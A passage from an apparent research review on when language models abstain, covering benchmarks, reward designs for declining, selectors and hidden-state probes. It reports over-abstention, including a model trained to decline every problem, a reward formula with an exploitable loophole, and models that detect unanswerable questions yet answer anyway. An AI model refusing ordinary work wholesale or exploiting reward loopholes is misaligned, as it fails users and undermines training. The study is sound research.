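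Kirichenko and colleagues report mainly recall because precision is close to 1 for most models on most of the datasets. They take this to mean that models rarely over-abstain. It is less reassuring for an operator. On a test with equal numbers of answerable and should-decline questions, a recall of 70% and a precision of 95% imply that the model declines 3.7% of answerable questions. If only 5% of real queries call for a refusal, half of that model's refusals will be mistakes. (Precision this high also sits awkwardly with the judge's 9% rate of false abstentions, which would hold it to about 89% on such a test.)

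### The near-distribution subsets

The clearest near-distribution cases in the collection are problems with their premises removed. For GSM8K (school word problems), MMLU-Math (school and college mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science), Kirichenko and colleagues kept each original problem and added a copy without the text before the final question. For MediQ, a medical test, they made the copies by deleting everything about the patient.

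Cutting a question down to its final sentence is a much cruder edit than deleting one example from a linguistics puzzle. One GPQA item becomes "Where did they meet, and where is the chain heading?", followed by four pairs of cell locations as answer choices. Most people would see at once that something is missing. The shortened copies have the same subject and final sentence as the originals, but a detector could probably tell the two groups apart by length alone.

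Even so, recall on these sets varies widely. The o1 column gives results for OpenAI's reasoning model at its default setting.

| Dataset | Form of the question | Llama 3.1 8B | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, premises removed | Open-ended | 91% | 95% |
| MMLU-Math, premises removed | Multiple choice | 70% | 70% |
| GPQA, premises removed | Multiple choice | 53% | 78% |

Llama's range on the near-distribution subsets, from 53% to 91%, is almost as wide as its range across all six reasons to decline. So these subsets are not uniformly harder than the rest, and something other than nearness must account for much of the variation.

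The form of the question is one possible explanation. Both models do best on the open-ended set, and on MediQ, which is also multiple choice, recall falls almost to zero. A list of options can lead a model to pick one. In one published example, a model is asked how fast a ladder is sliding down a wall but isn't given the ladder's length. The model mentions the missing length several times in its reasoning, then writes "since we're given answer choices, perhaps we can work backwards" and picks an option. But the lack of a suitable option can't be the whole explanation, because models often did not choose the explicit option to abstain in the medical test by Machcha and colleagues.

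Two other categories contain near-distribution questions that were not made by deletion. One is false-premise questions, which produce the lowest recall in the first table. The question about Orwell, for example, differs from an answerable one by a single name. The other is stale questions, which are even closer to answerable ones because their wording is ordinary and only the date makes them unanswerable. Llama still declines 95% of them. Models have learned to add a disclaimer about their training cutoff when asked about current events, and the judge counts that disclaimer as an abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that further training of a Llama model reduced precision on stale questions, as one would expect if the model added the disclaimer when asked answerable questions too.

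### Scale and reasoning training

The Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had average recalls of 66%, 64% and 68%, and Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that scale has almost no effect on abstention. Their results for Tülu 3, which other researchers trained from the same Llama base models, are a counterexample, with recall rising from 51% at 8 billion parameters to 66% at 70 billion. Scale seems to make little difference when the training applied to the base model already produces a model that abstains well at 8 billion parameters, as Meta's did, and a considerable difference otherwise.

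Training for reasoning had a much larger effect in two of the tested cases. Each reasoning model in the table appears below the ordinary model its developers made it from, except o1, whose starting point OpenAI has not published.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B (reasoning) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
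| s1.1 32B (reasoning) | 80% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 80% | 66% |

The two drops are 20 and 28 percentage points. The abstract of the AbstentionBench paper gives their mean as "24%", but that figure is in percentage points, and the relative loss is about a third. Abstention also worsened on mathematics and science questions, which these models answer best. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy but left abstention recall flat on the GSM8K set and lowered it on another set of unanswerable word problems.

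OpenAI's o1 reasons at length but abstains about as often as GPT-4o. The two models with large losses both learned to reason by imitating solutions that other models had written, and such solutions nearly always end in an answer. Tülu 3's last training stage used the other common method, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and average recall fell by only two points at 8B and one point at 70B. Kirichenko and colleagues call this a surprising degradation, but it is far too small to explain the losses in the table. The content of the reasoning examples may matter more than reasoning itself.

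These models are all old now, but more recent open models show a similar pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions from six model families, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1, on questions from AbstentionBench and QuestBench. QuestBench's negatives are school mathematics problems with a single quantity removed, so they are closer to answerable problems than those with no premises at all. The reasoning versions had a wider gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained. Better answering alone can widen this gap, but the reasoning versions also tended to abstain less reliably.

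Tsvilodub and colleagues also found that the first mention of missing information usually appeared in the first quarter of a model's reasoning. The reasoning then continued, often at greater length than for answerable questions. In a small experiment with 83 participants, people took about as long over unanswerable questions as over answerable ones.

A system prompt can recover some of the loss. Kirichenko and colleagues raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models by instructing them to question false assumptions, ask for clarification and say "I don't know" when evidence is insufficient. But their prompt names most of the situations in the benchmark. A hospital writing a similar prompt would have to foresee the kinds of near-distribution queries its users would send.

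### Rewarding a model for stopping early

If a model notices the gap early and then talks itself into an answer, training could reward it for stopping. Tsvilodub and colleagues tried this with three reasoning models of about 4 billion parameters and one of 8 billion. Their reward is

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the outcome is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*,

where *n* is the number of sentences in the reasoning and *k* is the position of the first one to mention missing information. Suppose a model writes 40 sentences, notes the gap in the tenth and correctly abstains. The last term is 0.5 × 30/40, so the reward is 0.625. If it stops after the twelfth sentence, the reward rises to 0.92.

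An awkward side effect of the formula is that it rewards a wrong guess more when the model's reasoning never mentions the missing information. In that case the last term is zero and the model receives 0.5. A model that first mentions the gap in the tenth of 40 sentences and then guesses wrongly receives 0.125. The models do not appear to have exploited this, since Tsvilodub and colleagues observed that the reasoning mostly became shorter while the first mention stayed in place or moved earlier.

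Average recall rose by 0.175 according to the paper's results section and by 14.7% according to its abstract. Reasoning became 44% shorter, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 0.03. Simpler rewards improved abstention more, so the improvement can't be attributed to the stopping reward. These figures cover the 4B models on AbstentionBench questions, excluding subjective and false-premise ones.

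| Training reward | Abstention recall | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 69% | 72% |
| Correct outcome only | 85% | 69% |
| Correct outcome, with a penalty for length | 84% | 64% |
| Correct outcome and early stopping | 77% | 72% |

Rewarding only the outcome raised recall by 16 points but lowered accuracy by 3 points. The early-stopping reward raised recall by 8 points without lowering accuracy. As with Models A and B earlier, which is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is, but early stopping clearly shortens reasoning.

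More training did not always help on problems with one quantity deleted. After 20 steps, the Qwen3 model answered 95.4% of complete school problems correctly and declined 76.6% of those with a deletion. After 200 steps, the reported figures had fallen to 76.2% and 72.6%. In a separate comparison on held-out answerable and unanswerable questions, the fully trained model declined 18.4% of the answerable ones. All the training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, so the experiment does not show whether the improvement would carry over to unanswerable questions made in another way.

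### Training on hard questions, testing on unanswerable ones

TIAR is a better test of whether learned abstention carries over to other kinds of questions. Pan and colleagues trained models on 656 factual questions that all have answers, many of which the models didn't know, so the models learned to decline when they didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on all of AbstentionBench, which includes many questions that nobody could answer as posed.

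The method samples eight replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average, according to how many standard deviations above it they are. Changing the reward for abstaining therefore also changes how strongly correct replies are reinforced. Suppose one reply is right, three are wrong and four abstain. With rewards of 1, −1 and 0, the average is −0.25, and the right reply is 1.89 standard deviations above it. The share of attempts that succeed is 1/4, so TIAR's formula of 1 − 2*p* would give each abstention 0.5 instead of 0. Simply substituting that reward raises the average to 0 and leaves the right reply only 1.26 standard deviations above it. The model then learns less from its one success on a hard question, where successes are most valuable.

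Pan and colleagues avoid this by computing the standardised scores with the old rewards and then adding 0.5 to the scores of abstentions only. When they tried the simple substitution, accuracy fell by 0.76 points and abstention F1 rose by only 0.15.

The improvement from the full method is hard to distinguish from chance. It beat the fixed rewards on abstention F1 in 17 of AbstentionBench's 31 subsets, but 31 tosses of a fair coin give at least 17 heads more than a third of the time. It beat them on accuracy in 11 of 24. Each result comes from one training run. Pan and colleagues chose the strength of the adjustment by comparing AbstentionBench scores, which biases the result in their favour. One weaker setting made both F1 and accuracy collapse, although settings on either side of it worked, so luck in training may matter more than the method.

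The paper's abstract claims the best F1 in five of the six categories, but the discussion of the main results names only three wins, one with Llama and two with Qwen. On questions with unknown answers, the paper's 8B model had a higher F1 than three larger commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Those questions mostly concern future events and unsolved problems, which a model can often recognise from the topic, so the result provides little evidence of how the model handles near misses.

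### Varying the reward for declining

The reward for declining can also be adjusted. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, *c* for declining and 0 for an error. Declining then has a higher expected reward than answering whenever the chance of being right is below *c*. This is equivalent to the earlier penalty rule with *k* = *c*/(1 − *c*), so a *c* of 0.8 corresponds to a penalty of 4.

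Ordinary reinforcement learning on this reward can fail completely. With *c* at 0.4, a small Qwen3 model learned to decline every training problem. A model that is right 30% of the time earns more by always declining, and once it nearly always declines, it rarely attempts an answer it could learn from. If it declines with probability 0.98 and succeeds and errs with probability 0.01 each, the slope of the expected reward towards success is about 0.006.

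Arora and colleagues replace the expected reward with

(1 − *c*) log *P*(success) + *c* log(1 − *P*(error)).

In the same position, the push towards success is about 0.59, a hundred times as strong, because the logarithm magnifies changes in a small probability. (The model still has to succeed in at least one sampled attempt before it can learn from success.)

The new formula also changes the model's optimal behavior. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and *p* is below *c*, the formula is highest when the model attempts the question with probability (1 − *c*)/(1 − *p*). With *c* at 0.8 and *p* at 0.2, the model should try a quarter of the time, whereas under the original reward it should never try. Setting *c* to 0.8 therefore gives developers a looser rule than a strict 80% confidence threshold.

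Arora and colleagues trained one 4B model for five values of *c*, each with its own instruction, from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". On AIME, a demanding mathematics competition, moving from the least cautious setting to the most cautious cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. But the least cautious setting succeeded on at most 20.9% of problems, so the most cautious succeeded on at most 17.8%, and at least a third of its answers were still wrong.

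Every AIME problem has an answer, so these refusals concern only difficulty. Arora and colleagues then ran the same model on AbstentionBench, where its average abstention F1 rose from 0.472 at *c* = 0.2 to 0.677 at *c* = 0.8. An ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 0.590. They describe this as a hint of generalisation, and their caution is justified because declining every question scores 0.667 on a test where half the questions call for a refusal. Some of the rise could also come from the instruction to be careful, which a model might follow without any special training.

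AbstentionBench is also an imperfect measure of what this model learned. Training rewarded the model for refusing questions that are too hard, and the benchmark's F1 score can't separate those refusals from careless ones.

### A trained policy or a separate selector

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) directly compares two approaches on Qwen3-14B. The first trains the model itself to answer or say "IDK". The second leaves the model unchanged and trains a selector, a second copy of the model with small added components, to estimate how likely a proposed answer is to be right. The system shows the answer only if this estimate exceeds a threshold τ. Each correct answer scores 1 − τ, each error scores −τ and declining scores 0, so answering improves the total only if the error rate among the answers is below 1 − τ.

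The baseline is a filter that prompts the original model to judge whether its own answer is true and calibrates the result on 500 questions. Terven and colleagues trained and calibrated the selector on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and then applied it unchanged to NQ-Open, a collection of questions from Google searches.

| Test and threshold | Highest useful error rate | Original filter: coverage and error rate | Selector: coverage and error rate |
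|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, τ = 0.65 | 35% | 40.2%, 23.0% | 40.9%, 16.2% |
| TriviaQA, τ = 0.85 | 15% | 0.1%, 0% | 20.9%, 11.3% |
| NQ-Open, τ = 0.65 | 35% | 21.2%, 63.2% | 14.7%, 45.7% |
| NQ-Open, τ = 0.85 | 15% | 0.2%, 100% | 4.3%, 33.8% |

On TriviaQA, the selector clearly outperforms the original filter. Terven and colleagues report that mean coverage rose from 20.2% to 30.9% and the error rate fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. Almost all the extra coverage comes from the stricter threshold, where the original filter answered only two of 2,000 questions. At the looser threshold, both answer about the same number of questions, but the selector makes fewer mistakes.

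On NQ-Open, the selector's error rate is so high at both thresholds that a system that always outputs "IDK" would do better under this scoring. The selector still ranks answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.787 for separating right from wrong answers, compared with 0.648 for the original score. The failure to transfer was mainly in the calibration, the step that turns a score into a probability. Both datasets consist of short factual questions in English, but moving between them still made the threshold unreliable.

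Strict grading accounts for part of the shortfall. In a review of 150 replies, 40 that the automatic grader had marked wrong for not matching a reference answer were correct. Correcting those grades brought the selector's average score on NQ-Open close to zero, indistinguishable from the score for always declining.

Training the model itself gave no consistent improvement. Terven and colleagues tried four recipes with three random starts each, and the differences between recipes changed sign from one start to another. For example, making the reward depend on the requested threshold raised the average score by 0.051 and 0.075 in two runs and lowered it by 0.019 in the third. One obstacle they identify is that training compares sampled replies with each other. If all the replies attempt an answer, a higher penalty for errors lowers every reward by the same amount, so the comparison is unchanged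 and the model learns nothing from the penalty.

Yang and colleagues found the opposite, with trained models beating separate probes. But their models judged a problem before attempting it, and their probes were much simpler than a 14B selector that reads the proposed answer. The two studies therefore don't show whether a policy or a selector is better in general. Neither tests near-distribution abstention, because every question in TriviaQA and NQ-Open has a reference answer. A selector that judges whether an answer is factually right would probably approve a correct answer to the question about the non-pregnant adult, even though the hospital wants the assistant to decline that question.

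### What a league table can show

Commercial rankings of abstention have the same limitation. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025 to measure factual knowledge and hallucination together. Scores range from −100 to 100, and a right answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and a refusal scores nothing. The company defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all replies that are not correct, so the rate indicates how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining when it lacks the answer.

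The index and the hallucination rate can rank the same models in opposite orders. On the 800 answerable queries in the earlier example, Model A gives 630 right answers, 70 wrong ones and 100 refusals, for an index of 70 and a hallucination rate of 41%. Model B, which never declines, has a better index, at 75, but a worse hallucination rate, at 100%.

AA-Omniscience consists of questions with known answers, so it measures how a model handles gaps in its knowledge. It is not designed to test whether a model notices a missing premise, an unsupported passage or a question just outside its operator's scope. A model could rank first on such a benchmark because it knows more facts, yet still answer near-distribution questions it should decline, for example when deployed in a hospital. *PhantomBench*, which uses invented names, comes closer to testing whether a model declines such questions.

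AbstentionBench includes near-distribution questions, but its averages hide how models perform on them. Llama 3.1 8B and o1 both have an average recall of 66%, yet o1 is 25 points ahead on the science questions with their premises removed, so Llama must do better on other questions. An operator choosing between them for a task where users leave out essential details would need separate figures for each type of question, along with the share of complete questions that each model declines.

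## Evidence from the internal states of language models

A model that answers a query it should decline may have failed to detect the problem, or may have detected it and answered anyway. Benchmarks score only the reply, so they can't distinguish these cases. Developers need to know which occurred, because a model that missed the problem needs better information, while one that detected it needs to better use the information it already has.

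Researchers use probes to test whether a model's hidden states indicate that a question is unanswerable. A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that they train on the hidden states without changing the model. If a probe can sort new questions into answerable and unanswerable from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, information about answerability is present before the model writes anything.

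### Confidence and answerability

Wagner tested whether one signal can detect both wrong answers and unanswerable questions. He ran five models on 240 to 300 SelfAware questions each, half of them answerable, and sorted the questions into answerable ones the model got right, answerable ones it got wrong, and unanswerable ones. He then trained logistic regressions on the model's confidence and on its hidden state at the end of the prompt. He measured confidence by the average log-probability of the words in the answer and by how widely the model spread its probability over possible first words. The table gives AUROC on held-out questions.

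| Source and task | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence: right or wrong answer | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Confidence: answerable or not | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Hidden state: right or wrong answer | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Hidden state: answerable or not | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

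In most models, confidence distinguished correct answers from wrong ones fairly well but poorly predicted whether a question was answerable. In Gemma, standardised confidence averaged 0.77 for correct answers, −0.23 for wrong answers and −0.05 for answers to unanswerable questions. The answerability score from the hidden state averaged 0.90, 0.86 and −0.90 for the same groups, so it separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones but barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones.

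The low figures in the second row partly reflect how weak these models are. They answered only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions correctly, so most of the answerable group consisted of low-confidence errors, which look much like answers to unanswerable questions. Gemma's confidence separates wrong answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.82. Suppose it separates unanswerable questions from correct answers equally well, but doesn't separate them from wrong answers at all. Weighting the two cases by their share of the answerable questions gives an expected AUROC of 0.28 × 0.82 + 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.59, close to the measured 0.56. With the same separation, a model that was right 90% of the time would score 0.79. Wagner reports no trend with scale, but none of his models was accurate enough to test this.

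The hidden-state result may also be flawed, because the answerability probe's training labels put right and wrong answers in one class, which might be why it fails to separate them. Wagner therefore retrained the probe without the wrongly answered questions, and it still separated them from the unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98. This addresses the labelling problem but not SelfAware's mixed sources, because a probe that had only learned to recognise the source would pass the same test.

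Wagner also built a filter that lets a question through only when both scores clear their own thresholds. It had to let through at most 15% of unanswerable questions and at most half of those the model would get wrong, with statistical bounds checked on a separate set of questions. For Llama, the filter let through 12 of the 16 test questions that the model could answer correctly, while a threshold on confidence alone let through 5. A classifier that merged the two signals let through 13. Using both signals helped here, though the numbers are small.

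### Real questions with false premises

On CREPE, where the source gives no such help, Wagner used 500 ordinary questions and 500 with false premises. Confidence distinguished them little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.58 even after training, while the hidden-state probes reached roughly 0.7.

He also asked the models directly whether they could answer the question correctly, and the probability of "yes" gave an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.66. Asking them to judge an answer they had already given produced 0.54 to 0.58. Asking whether the question rested on a false premise worked best in most cases, at 0.64 to 0.67 in four models, but Qwen2.5 3B scored 0.43, which is worse than chance.

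Wagner concludes that no question put to the models recovers as much information as their internal signal. However, the probes were trained on labelled CREPE questions, while the models were shown no examples. Probes trained on SelfAware scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE. For the four models that could judge premises, these scores were within 0.03 of those from asking about the premise directly. Much of the probes' advantage therefore comes from training on the same kind of question.

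A trained probe can still be useful. When Wagner told Llama to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound questions. He then gave that instruction only for the questions the probe rated most likely to contain a false assumption, about 35% of the total. The model then challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions.

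With equal numbers of sound and false-premise questions, the precision of the challenges rose from 56% to 75%, so his description of it as roughly tripling is too generous. The ratio of deserved to undeserved challenges rose from 1.3 to 3. Only about a quarter of the questions in CREPE's test set rest on a false premise, and at that share half of the probe-guided challenges would be to sound questions.

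### Questions that a document can't answer

More often, the hospital assistant's search returns a relevant passage that lacks the answer. Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *ELOQ*, using 2,000 news articles from 2024, most of them too recent for the tested models to have seen in training. A language model listed the claims in each article, hid a third of them and guessed what the hidden ones might be. After removing any guess that the article supported, it wrote a question about each remaining one. These questions are close to answerable ones by one practical measure, in that five search methods found the source article among their top ten results for 75% to 85% of them.

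Peng and colleagues trained a small neural network classifier on the final hidden states of three models, using about 15,000 of these questions and ordinary ones. On 216 questions that people had labelled, the classifier beat direct prompting in all three models. With Llama 3.2 3B, it was about as accurate as prompting Llama 3.1 70B, which is more than twenty times larger. Peng and colleagues infer that the models' internal states contain the information needed to detect such questions even when direct prompting fails.

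The comparison favours the classifier in two ways. The classifier was trained on thousands of examples, while the prompt contained none. The prompt also asked whether the question mentioned people, places or other entities absent from the article, but an article can mention every entity in a question without answering it. A fairer prompt would have asked whether the article answers the question.

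The classifier may also have learned to recognize differences in style, because Peng and colleagues instructed the generator to make the out-of-scope questions confusing and the others clear and free of false assumptions. Every other method beat their baseline trained on ready-made text embeddings, so the task needs more than general similarity between question and article. Testing a classifier on the questions alone would show how well style predicts whether a question is out of scope.

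### Wording as a shortcut

Later experiments control for wording more carefully. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained probes on six newer models and six datasets. Two of the datasets consist of mathematics problems with missing information, two pair questions with passages that don't contain the answer, and two contain questions whose answers nobody knows. On SelfAware, a classifier based on word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.94, higher than that of Wagner's word-based classifier.

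Minimal pairs remove most of the help that wording gives a classifier. In SUM, one of the mathematics sets, each unanswerable problem is a lightly edited version of an answerable one. In the study's version of MuSiQue, the question stays the same, but a similar, uninformative paragraph replaces one of the supporting ones. The word-frequency classifier scored 0.24 on SUM and 0.48 on MuSiQue. Its SUM score is probably so low because it had often trained on a problem's near-identical partner, which has the opposite label. The hidden-state probes scored at least 0.44 higher than the classifier on every mathematics and passage dataset.

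*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) trained probes on the hidden states of reasoning models as they worked through 2,000 pairs of problems from SUM. It concludes that a model may recognise that a problem is unanswerable and still fail to abstain. This is consistent with Tsvilodub and colleagues' finding that models mention missing information early in their written reasoning. Kamiński and colleagues repeated the probing on one of these models, a 7B version of DeepSeek R1, and obtained an AUROC of 0.871 on SUM. This is some of the clearest evidence that a model's hidden states distinguish unanswerable near-distribution questions from answerable ones.

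A probe with thousands of inputs might also fit almost any labels. To check this, Kamiński and colleagues shuffled the labels. AUROC fell to between 0.47 and 0.52, so the probes had not simply overfitted.

AUROC on SelfAware, which has no minimal pairs, fell from about 0.995 to between 0.81 and 0.92 after everything that word frequencies could predict was removed from the hidden states. Some signal remains beyond individual words, although this procedure can't remove every difference in topic or style. SelfAware's high scores are much weaker evidence about near-distribution questions than the lower scores on SUM and CREPE.

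### Transfer to new questions

A probe that works on one dataset may fail on another. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023), an early probing experiment, 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable examples were enough to train a linear classifier for each task. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) compared this type of classifier with a single direction, the average hidden state of unanswerable examples minus that of answerable ones. The score for a new question is how far its hidden state lies along that direction.

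On questions from the dataset used in training, the classifier caught about 87% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 83% for the direction. On unseen datasets, its recall fell by an average of 30.2%, while the direction's fell by only 7.4%. A logistic regression can fit any quirk that separates the training examples, which may be why it transfers less well. On MuSiQue, however, classifiers trained on other datasets had an F1 8 to 12 points higher than the direction's.

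The direction fails to transfer partly because of its threshold. Resetting the threshold for each new dataset raised F1 by 2.7% to 23.7%, so the direction's ranking transferred better than its threshold. Mislabelling also made the direction look worse than it was. Lavi and colleagues inspected 100 of its errors and judged the dataset's label wrong in 26.

How well a probe transfers between datasets also depends on why the questions are unanswerable. Kamiński and colleagues found that probes transferred between their two mathematics sets with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.97, and between SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.90. Probes trained on SelfAware scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on SUM. Kamiński and colleagues leave open whether this is because models represent an unknowable fact and a missing premise differently, since the result changed with the layer, and removing the part of the hidden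 state that wording could predict raised the AUROC to between 0.77 and 0.80 in three of the six models.

Probes trained on single questions failed more sharply on conversations. They were tested on 423 conversations constructed so that the user reveals the details of a task one message at a time. In at least 74% of the conversations, the probe indicated too early, typically by one or two messages, that the model had enough information. Probes trained on the conversations themselves scored about 0.93, but a word-frequency classifier scored 0.91, so these probes may have learned little beyond the wording. A probe that works well on complete questions could therefore fail when a clinician describes a patient over several messages.

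Kamiński and colleagues also used probes, each trained on other datasets, to decide when four models should abstain on single questions. The probes raised the share of questions handled correctly by 15 to 21 percentage points over the unmodified models, but a one-line instruction to abstain did 5 to 9 points better than the probes. The threshold was again the problem, since in two of the models the probe triggered abstention on 94% to 99% of the mathematics problems and none of the SQuAD questions. Within most datasets, the probe still ranked unanswerable questions above answerable ones more often than chance.

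### Testing whether models use the signal

A probe can also find information that has no effect on the model's reply. For example, a question's length may well be decodable from hidden states without determining whether the model answers. To test whether the information has an effect, researchers have to change the hidden state and measure what the model does next, even if they have better probes and cleaner datasets.

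Lavi and colleagues tested this by adding their direction to the hidden state just before the model replied. The prompt included instructions to answer "unanswerable" where appropriate. At the highest strength, the models declined 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. When the researchers subtracted the direction at the same strength, the models declined 19.4% of unanswerable questions and 2.0% of answerable ones.

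The direction can therefore cause abstention, but strengthening it made the models decline nearly everything, which is more like lowering the threshold for abstention than improving the judgement of each question. Some effect was also likely because Lavi and colleagues had tested many candidate directions and picked the one that most increased the probability of the reply "unanswerable". A more informative experiment would use minimal pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions, move the hidden state of the unanswerable question only as far as its partner's, and test whether the model starts to answer. Neither Wagner nor Kamiński and colleagues intervened on hidden states, so their results show only what a probe can decode.

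### Familiar names and missing facts

Models may hold information about whether a question is answerable and still answer when it is not. One proposed reason is that whether some models answer depends partly on whether they recognise a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such recognition with sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a hidden state as a sum of a few components from a large learned set. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Across all four types, some components were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones.

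Ferrando and colleagues found that strengthening the "unknown" component made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question in a set of 100 about unknown entities, and could make it refuse to say where LeBron James was born. Strengthening the "known" component reduced refusals slightly. Randomly chosen components served as controls. The added signal was about twice as large as the hidden state, so these tests pushed the model far outside its normal operation. A gentler test gives better evidence about ordinary behaviour. When they altered the model's weights so that it could no longer add the "unknown" component to its hidden state, refusals fell sharply. Effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

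The same components also affected how the models retrieve facts. Attention heads move information between words, and some of them copy facts about an entity to the point where the answer begins. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" component reduced this attention even for known names.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. According to the paper, the model declines by default, and components that respond to a known entity suppress this default. This can happen even when the model lacks the fact it needs. In the paper's example, the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy is familiar enough to suppress the refusal.

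A signal that depends only on a name would explain some failures on near-distribution queries. It is the same for every question about the named person, whether or not the model knows the answer, so it can't help the model choose which of those questions to decline. Tests with invented names, such as Jung and Gonen's, expose this failure less directly, because an invented name as a whole should be unfamiliar.

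Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured the gap between familiarity and knowledge in four Polish models. He asked each model about 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones, taking five answers to each question. Probes separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly in every model, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. But the smallest model was consistently correct for none of the famous athletes, and the largest was consistently correct for 19. A more lenient grader, which tolerated answers cut off by the length limit, raised those counts to 6 and 33.

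Right and wrong answers about the famous athletes were much harder to tell apart. The best probe reached 0.93 on the largest model, but results varied so much between models and grading rules that Brzezinka treats the finding as only suggestive. Ferrando and colleagues also found a component that separated right answers from wrong ones in an earlier Gemma model, but its AUROC was only 0.73.

The Polish models also declined in only 2 of 2,520 answers, although two-thirds of the questions were about obscure or invented athletes. They evidently had no strong default to decline, despite an almost perfect internal signal of familiarity. Whether a model acts on that signal probably depends on how its developers trained it to refuse.

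Ferrando and colleagues showed by intervention that changing a familiarity signal can change whether a model refuses, but not how often familiarity causes ordinary errors. They discarded entities that were neither clearly known nor clearly unknown, and did not separately test familiar names paired with facts the model lacks. Brzezinka measured familiarity and errors together but did not intervene. A direct test would ask a model questions about one famous person, including some it knows the answer to and some it doesn't, while weakening the "known" signal, and measure how often it refuses each kind.

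The hospital's question about the non-pregnant adult contains familiar medical terms instead of a famous name. Those terms might push the model towards answering in the same way, but none of these experiments tested that.
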